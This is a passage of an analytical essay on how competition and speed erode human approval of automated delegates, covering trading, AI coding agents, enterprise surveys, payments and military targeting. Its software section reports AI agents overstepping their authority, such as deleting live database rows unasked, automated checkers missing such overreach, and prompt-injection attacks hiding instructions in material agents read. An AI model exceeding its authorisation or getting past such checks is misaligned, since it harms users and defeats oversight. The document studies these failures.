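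A kill switch works only if somebody or something uses it in time, as Knight's 45 minutes show. Trading halts give people more time to act. Since the flash crash, US exchanges have generally paused a stock for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, the whole stock market normally stops for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020.

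A trading halt stops everyone, so a trader who spends ten minutes thinking doesn't lose an order to one who acts at once. But when many single stocks are paused, funds that hold them can become harder to price. This happened on 24 August 2015, when US markets had nearly 1,300 such pauses.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose changing how traders compete by having exchanges collect orders and match them in auctions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Everyone who trades in an auction would get the same price.

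Under this system, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster than the market maker gains only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction. With auctions every tenth of a second, that is 0.1% of the time. Even then, if several fast traders want the market maker's shares at $10.02, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards the new value of $10.05. In continuous trading, the first to arrive would have bought at the old price. Budish and colleagues also expect the market to hold more orders at each price, which would make small flash crashes less likely.

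Auctions held every tenth of a second are still too frequent for human approval. A market maker who needs two seconds to approve a trade would miss 20 auctions. If auctions took place once a minute, she would be too late only for news in the last two seconds, or about 3% of the time, but investors would have to wait up to a minute to trade. An exchange that was alone in adopting this interval would also risk losing investors to a continuous market. It is therefore much easier to remove the advantage of being microseconds faster than to give a person time to approve each trade.

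Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They calculated this figure from London data rather than measuring it in a trial. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading, so at least one large exchange has moved in the opposite direction from the reform.

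A speed bump is a smaller change. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader can trade against them. In 2016, the SEC decided that a quote could still count as "immediate" with a delay this short. The delay is at least 35 times as long as a typical London race, but a person who needs two seconds to respond would need a delay more than 5,000 times as long as IEX's.

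The law may change again. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposed in June to abolish the rule that protects automated quotes and the definition of an automated quote. A summary published by Mondaq notes that exchanges could then have more freedom to try different auctions. Human quotes would no longer be at a legal disadvantage, but they would be as slow as they are now, and no rule would require anyone to wait for them.

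### Decisions that people still sign

Banks that let computers trade without approval still send large loans to a committee. Skipping the discussion would save little time, as with the choice of a hospital design. If a $50 million loan takes three weeks to prepare, a two-hour meeting adds less than 2% to the work.

The loss from a mistake is also much larger. If one such loan in 100 is a mistake that costs $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000 a loan. Ignoring any business lost through delay, a committee that costs $5,000 to convene would pay for itself by preventing 2.5% of that loss. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, would prevent enough loss if they did as well with loans.

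Approving each small trade fails this test even without a rival. Two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $2. If one trade in 1,000 is an error that loses $30, the expected loss is three cents per trade. The large losses come from thousands of bad trades in a row, and an automatic limit on the total position guards against those better than a person reviewing trades one at a time.

People have even more reason to keep approving mergers themselves, because mergers are rare and hard to undo, and company law generally requires approval by directors and often shareholders. Competing bidders face much the same requirement, so it slows them all. Small consumer loans are more like trades because lenders decide large numbers of them by computer, though some laws give applicants a right to human review. Even on a large loan, the committee may have only nominal control if a delegate wrote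 the analysis behind its decision.

### AI agents in trading firms

Large language models typically take seconds to work through a problem, so they are poorly suited to trading that is decided in microseconds. They are more useful for researching companies, choosing investments or writing the programs that trade. Most of this work can wait for a person to approve it, so the history of market making is weak evidence of whether people will keep doing so.

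Full autonomy was still uncommon in finance as a whole in 2024. That year, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed the British financial firms they supervise and found that 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the fully autonomous share may well be higher now.

FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report about AI agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more concerned about the combined behavior of many agents. It warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models could all make the same trades in a crisis, and that a model might learn that market stress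 is profitable and act to bring it about. Limits on a single firm's orders could do nothing to prevent the first danger, because every firm might stay within its own limit while they all sold at once.

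## Software agents and the firms that deploy them

Traders stopped approving individual trades because slow quotes lost money. Programmers have also been giving up approval steps, although few would lose a customer by answering a prompt a minute late. People use AI agents most in software development, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so that field offers the best record of how people's supervision of a delegate changes as they get used to it.

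### From approving to interrupting

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users turned on automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study. Anthropic explains both changes as a shift in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each action can refuse a bad step without interrupting the agent, while someone who has turned off the approval prompts has to watch the work and stop it when it goes wrong.

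These figures may partly reflect who keeps using the agent. People who disliked its mistakes may have left before their 750th session, in which case automatic approval would become more common even if nobody changed their habits. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. An interruption rate of 9% shows that they were still paying some attention, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions they stopped in time.

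Anthropic also described a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. It cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Somebody still needs to check the work of a delegate that fails at half of such tasks, so users had good reason to limit its autonomy. But the overhang suggests that competition had not yet forced programmers to use all the autonomy available.

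By August 2026, users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action, though far fewer of its plans. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 was dangerous. The experiment with 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, is better evidence of carelessness, as are the steps users took to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered Python or another program that can run almost any instruction, so they came close to approving everything.

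Much of this was probably due more to annoyance than to competition. A programmer who clicks through hundreds of prompts does all the work of reviewing and gets little protection in return. She may drop review simply because it isn't worth her time, as in the model of a principal without a competitor.

### A machine in place of the approver

Anthropic responded by making auto mode, in which software does the checking, the default on its individual and team plans in August, except for users who had already chosen a different setting. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default on those plans the next week. It let large organisations choose at first and promised to warn their administrators before changing the default. It also stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on the individual and team plans for the extra computing that these checks require.

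According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software lets the agent read and search files without a check. The agent can also edit files inside the project freely, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The software checks most other actions, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project. A fast filter that errs towards blocking screens each of these actions. If it flags one, a slower check examines the action more closely and decides whether to allow it.

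The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It has to judge what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), the agent is not allowed to delete the copies on a shared server, because the user might have meant only the ones on her own machine. Users can also specify which outside services to trust and which actions to block.

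When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. If there is no user to ask, it stops.

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

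| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts false alarms from 85 to 4 in every 1,000 harmless actions, but the system then misses more than twice as much real overreach. Principals make a similar trade between safety and speed when they decide where to put approval steps, though here the developer has made most of that decision for them. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could be between 9% and 30%.

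In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. This fits auto mode's poor result in the outside test on ambiguous requests. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate much better than no checking but arguably worse than careful human review of every action. It has since strengthened the checker, and after two weeks of simulated attacks by Apollo Research, a safety lab, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

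Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. At Gusto, a software company, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the check is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done something as serious as deleting rows from a live database without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show which mode had more serious cases overall, because the systems may have flagged a different share of sessions in each. If they had flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode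 sessions, serious cases would have been slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 per 100,000 sessions against 6.3. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### Three choices instead of two

The earlier game gave each principal a choice between human review and none. Automated review is a third option, and it can remain worthwhile under competition that eliminates human review. In the middle case from that game, both principals drop human review because it prevents a loss of 2 but costs 3 in money and lost business. Suppose an automated check costs a tenth as much as human review and stops 83% of the expected loss of 4. It would prevent a loss of 3.32 at a cost of 0.3, so a principal would keep it even against a rival who checks nothing.

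The same check leaves an expected loss of only 0.68, so even a perfect human reviewer would prevent less loss than the direct cost of review, which is 1. Even a principal with no rival would then drop human review. Automated review may protect principals from the worst effects of a race while leading them to drop human approval sooner.

These numbers are based on the assumption that every missed action does equal harm, which is doubtful. They also exclude failures of the checker itself. A flaw in a checker that runs by default exposes every customer at once, whereas a careless programmer endangers only her own project. The company that makes the delegate usually makes the checker too, and both may miss the same problems.

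Other makers of coding agents have moved in the same direction. Gomes and McPeak, who announced Auto-review for the coding tool Cursor, likewise argue that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an Auto-review mode, and a Full Access mode without that review.

Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Codex with Claude Code. The testers ran 72 attacks ten times each. Each attack tried to make the agent do something like steal data or commit fraud by hiding instructions in material it would read.

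| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded with automated review | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |

Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks against Codex by about 69%. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help. The test therefore shows a large difference between the models but gives very little evidence about which company has the better checker. It also left out the safeguards in each company's browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

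### What the extra speed is worth

Among the teams and enterprises that adopted auto mode, Anthropic reports, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests, the bundles of code changes that programmers submit for checking and merging. By the rule about the slowest part of a process, this would mean that waiting for approval had taken up 20% of their time:

1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

That is probably too high. Anthropic didn't assign programmers to auto mode at random, and those who chose it may already have been more productive or had work that suits an unattended agent. If they had been shipping 15% more to begin with, auto mode would have added only about 9%. The number of pull requests can also rise because programmers divide the same work into more pieces or ship more changes that somebody later has to reverse. Anthropic could settle much of this by randomizing the default setting for some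 customers and counting the changes still in use three months later.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Output rose far less than ninefold, presumably because other parts of the job, such as checking finished code, still take time. Even a true gain of 25% would be a modest advantage compared with that in trading, where a slow quote can lose every race. A software firm that kept its permission prompts could match a rival's output by hiring a quarter more programmers. That would be expensive, but a firm with loyal customers might survive the expense for years.

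### Where people still check

Anthropic's customers have moved much of their review to the end of the work. Two of them, Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, don't need anyone to approve the thousands of small steps before that. At Nuro, Kai Zhou started an agent at ten in the evening. It worked until five, and three pull requests were waiting in the morning. A team at Adobe has an agent build and verify web pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished changes.

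They still check some actions beforehand. When an agent reviews a colleague's code for Zhou, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a company that gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto verifies every action by hand when an agent works on live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

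Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be unusually satisfied. But their habits make sense, because programmers keep a history of every file and can restore earlier versions. A mistake inside a project therefore does little harm if somebody finds it before release. Nobody can recall an e-mail or restore a customer's trust that way, so software is well suited to late review but a poor guide to fields where most actions are final.

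Late review also depends on how well people read finished work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code. If agents produce 25% more changes, reviewers must spend 25% more time on them or give each one less attention. People still approve the work, but their approval can become a formality, as it did with the permission prompts.

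### Firms that bar autonomous decisions

Most of what we know about other kinds of work comes from surveys of executives. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%.

Many large firms also say they restrict their agents. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) describes a survey of technology companies that the consulting firm KPMG released in October. The share that had identified high-risk uses in which an agent may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter, while the share that had deployed agents reached 100%. KPMG's earlier *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) had already put the first share at 64%, which suggests that the rise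 was not a sudden retreat from autonomy.

| Firms that bar autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 64% | 22% | 67% |
| All industries | 43% | not given | 49% |

KPMG surveys 100 leaders of large American technology companies each time. With a sample this small, chance could move the result by nine or ten points, but not from 64% to 22%. Firms are also unlikely to have repealed their rules in the spring and restored them by the autumn. KPMG may have changed the question or the list of possible answers. The 22% is harder to explain because it doesn't appear in KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026). The share hardly changed between the first and third quarters.

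Across all industries, the share of firms that bar agents from at least one use also rose only slightly, from the 43% Cybersecurity Dive reported early in the year to the 49% KPMG reported for the third quarter. Over the second and third quarters, the share of firms deploying agents grew from 53% to 62%. Both shares can rise together because a firm that bars agents from approving loans can still let them answer customers and order supplies.

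KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) reports that 63% of firms required people to validate what agents produce, up from 22% a year earlier. But in its report on technology companies, KPMG says that under this approach a person validates outputs without overseeing each action or decision. This is much like the late review that programmers now practise.

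Firms with the right to overrule an agent may use it only in some cases. In the second-quarter survey, 51% of technology leaders said their firms override an AI's output when it conflicts with the law, 45% when its confidence or quality score falls too low, and only 29% when it differs from their business judgement. If these answers are accurate, more firms correct their delegates for breaking rules than for pursuing the wrong aims, though a principal in charge would want to correct the wrong aims too.

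British financial firms appear to be more cautious. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents its joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that autonomous trading remains limited. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that 80% of the firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, though this presumably doesn't apply to the simpler programs that banks and funds have used for decades.

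The 2024 survey's figure was also 2%, but it measured the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, not the share of firms, so the two figures can't show a trend. The new figure counts against the claim that competition forces every principal to stop reviewing, at least so far and in a closely supervised industry. About 100 firms completed the survey, and they described their own practice.

A firm can keep a person in charge of trades without anyone understanding the system. Only 24% of the British firms said they had a deep understanding of the AI they bought from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. Stopping a system can also be slow. Most of the companies in Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had gone over its approved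 budget. A delegate that makes 1,000 decisions an hour would make 72,000 in three days. A firm might act faster in an emergency than it would over a budget overrun, but many principals evidently haven't prepared a quick way to stop their systems.

Controls on AI agents may not always be a handicap. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) links connected controls to greater reported savings. But well-run firms may be better at both controlling agents and saving money, and EY, like KPMG and Deloitte, sells advice to companies.

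### Buying while the principal is away

A delegate's purchase may be final, because the merchant may refuse to take the goods back. Under the payment standard AP2, a principal who won't be present for a purchase signs her limits in advance, in a document called a mandate. The signature is digital, so a merchant's software can detect any later change to the terms.

The protection depends on which limits she includes. Suppose a mandate allows headphones at up to $75 a pair but sets no limit on the number. A faulty delegate could order ten pairs and spend $750. If the mandate also caps the total at $75, the most she can lose is $75, provided the merchant and the payment company enforce the cap. Like the trading limits that brokers must apply, a total cap bounds the loss L without making anyone wait.

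A delegate can stay within its spending limit and still buy something its principal already owns, as happened with the duplicate snowboard in Anthropic's market experiment. The principal can reduce such mistakes by describing the item more exactly or by requiring approval for purchases above a certain price.

When something goes wrong, the signed record helps to show who made the mistake. If the delegate paid $90 under a $75 mandate, the merchant accepted an order that its software should have rejected. If the delegate paid $70 for the wrong model, who was at fault depends on how precisely the mandate described the headphones. But who pays for the mistake depends on the law and on the contracts between the shopper, the bank, the merchant and the delegate's provider.

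American law only partly protects a shopper whose software agent buys for her. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms, so she can't cancel an order merely because she never saw it. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts, often to $50 if they report a lost card or code within two business days. But the limit generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or code to, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised to use it.

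Congress passed that law in 1978 with human borrowers and thieves in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to an AI delegate that misreads an instruction. A shopper could have less protection against her delegate's mistake than against a stranger who steals her card. Until courts or regulators settle this, her best safeguards are probably a low total cap and a right to cancel, such as Amazon's 24-hour window.

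## Weapons and military targeting

Armed forces have strong reasons to check what their delegates do, because they can't undo a mistaken air strike the way a shopper can often cancel a mistaken order. But checking takes time, and people expect delays to do the most harm in war, where the enemy can attack in the meantime.

The disadvantage of human review depends on how much time there is to decide. A crew defending a base against an incoming missile may have about a minute, so it supervises the defense system and can veto a shot. Officers who choose buildings to bomb usually have hours or days, and they approve lists of targets that software helps them draw up. A leader considering using nuclear weapons should want as much time as possible, because a mistake could destroy both countries.

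### Missile defence

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience as an engineering psychologist working with the system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

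Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting them is too fast and complicated for a person to do step by step. According to Hawley, the Army then came to trust the system too much.

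During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were so broad that the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered a radio challenge, had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

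The Patriot crew decided to fire, but they added little to the computer's classification of the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

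Commanders then tried to add a check by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a decision, but didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. One battery fired at once. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

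The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot had done well against real missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable success in nine engagements. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, so even very rare errors could kill. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about 0.005% of flights. Those two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

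The Board found that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more operator control. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had also advised crews to operate the system manually. In terms of the earlier game, the speed advantage S is large when dozens of missiles are coming and small when nearly everything overhead is friendly, so whether the same weapon needs an approval step may depend on the conditions that day.

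After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Restoring approval carried its own risk, because a ballistic missile could hit before permission arrived. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the rule was never tested against one.

Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, and in 2017 he wrote that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script.

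People also make such mistakes with much less automation. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. In December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* (TWZ) attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

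### Maven and the strike on Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers identify targets and decide which to strike first. American forces used it when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days (Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*). Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that the opening pace was more than twice that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude within Maven to help generate and rank the targets.

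Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Some of this gain doesn't reduce human review. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting intelligence to aircraft in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. This helps crews avoid threats without requiring anyone to give up a decision to fire. But as preparation gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, as Gwern's rule about the slowest part of a process implies.

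On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An investigation began in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded its findings in July. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November.

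The public therefore has only press accounts of the causes. Several cite US officials who confirmed American involvement, and they blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

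Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Both companies have an interest in the answer. Human approval doesn't settle whether the software was at fault, since an officer can approve a target mainly because the software recommended it.

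The Pentagon may stay silent for much longer. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 shot down in 2003, according to a news story reprinted by the AI Incident Database.

### How much review the pace allows

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though reviewers working in parallel could each spend much longer on a target. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven that gives a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day. The earlier formula for the number of reviewers gives these results:

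| Pace | One target every | Reviewers on duty, at 10 minutes a target | Reviewers on duty, at two hours a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 3 | 29 |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 7 | 84 |
| 5,000 in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 35 | 417 |

A real review may need an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander, which would multiply these figures. Even so, the pace alone didn't rule out careful review, because the US armed forces could staff it and planners can check many fixed targets before a war begins.

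It is less clear whether the military provided this. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Judging this from outside would require knowing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

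If outdated intelligence caused the strike on the school, a recent satellite picture might have prevented it, but more time reviewing the same file probably would not have. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does. Lewis thinks that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries don't get AI tools that help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

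Speed also matters more for some targets than for others. A mobile missile launcher may drive away while an officer checks the intelligence, but a building will still be there in an hour. After the surprise of the first night, the attacker usually loses little by rechecking the intelligence on a building.

Speed didn't bring a quick victory over Iran either. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. The war is evidence against the assumption that the side that strikes faster will win. But a slower campaign might have gone worse, so one war can't show how much speed helps.

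### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires the design of such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot.

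A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attack, the situation Patriot's automatic mode was meant for. Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, so such software can greatly affect who dies even though it doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

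People still disagree about what the definition should cover. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Because the directive is Pentagon policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Other recent policy favours speed. Kane and Chaudhry describe a January 2026 strategy that calls for the military to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing rules not set by statute. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI, but named no office to ensure this and directed no money to it. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth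 plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Vincent reported in December that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for organising the command (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

None of these measures removes human judgement, but a 30-day deadline leaves little time to find out where a model fails. Kane and Chaudhry argue that such haste can backfire, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. An army that tests its delegates more slowly might therefore use them more.

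On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. It had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon said it didn't want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, but it would not let a supplier set the limits.

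On weapons, both sides described a similar limit but disagreed about who could enforce it. The outcome shows that one supplier can do little by holding out. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies that could provide frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Critch predicted this pattern, in which other firms replace one that refuses. New suppliers may have limits of their own. OpenAI, for example, said that its agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force, but a limit that one company negotiates doesn't bind its competitors.

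### Talks at the United Nations

An agreed minimum of human review for weapons would probably require a treaty. Civilian law is no substitute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", a concept for which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later developed a philosophical account. Many governments favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, which could still allow automatic missile defence.

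The Geneva group's mandate was to draw up the elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a text that all the others accept. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in November 2025, 156 countries voted in one of its committees for a resolution urging progress towards negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia. A treaty without those two would not bind some of the most advanced forces, and their rivals would have less reason to comply.

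The subject also came up in the Security Council in late November 2026, when Iran's ambassador said that rapid technological change was increasing the risks of escalation, miscalculation and civilian casualties, O'Connor reports. Iran is not neutral, but its position fits the earlier game. A rule that slows everyone helps a country that expects to be slower than its enemies more than it helps one that expects to be the fastest.

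### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022. In December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that positive human action is required to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That policy remained law when Biden left office.

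There is no public evidence that either China or the United States has broken the pledge. This is weak reassurance, because the statement did not set up inspections and both governments keep their command systems secret. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A leader could keep that decision but rely on software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. With a missile perhaps 15 minutes away, the leader might have no more chance to question the software than the Patriot crew had when they fired at the Tornado.

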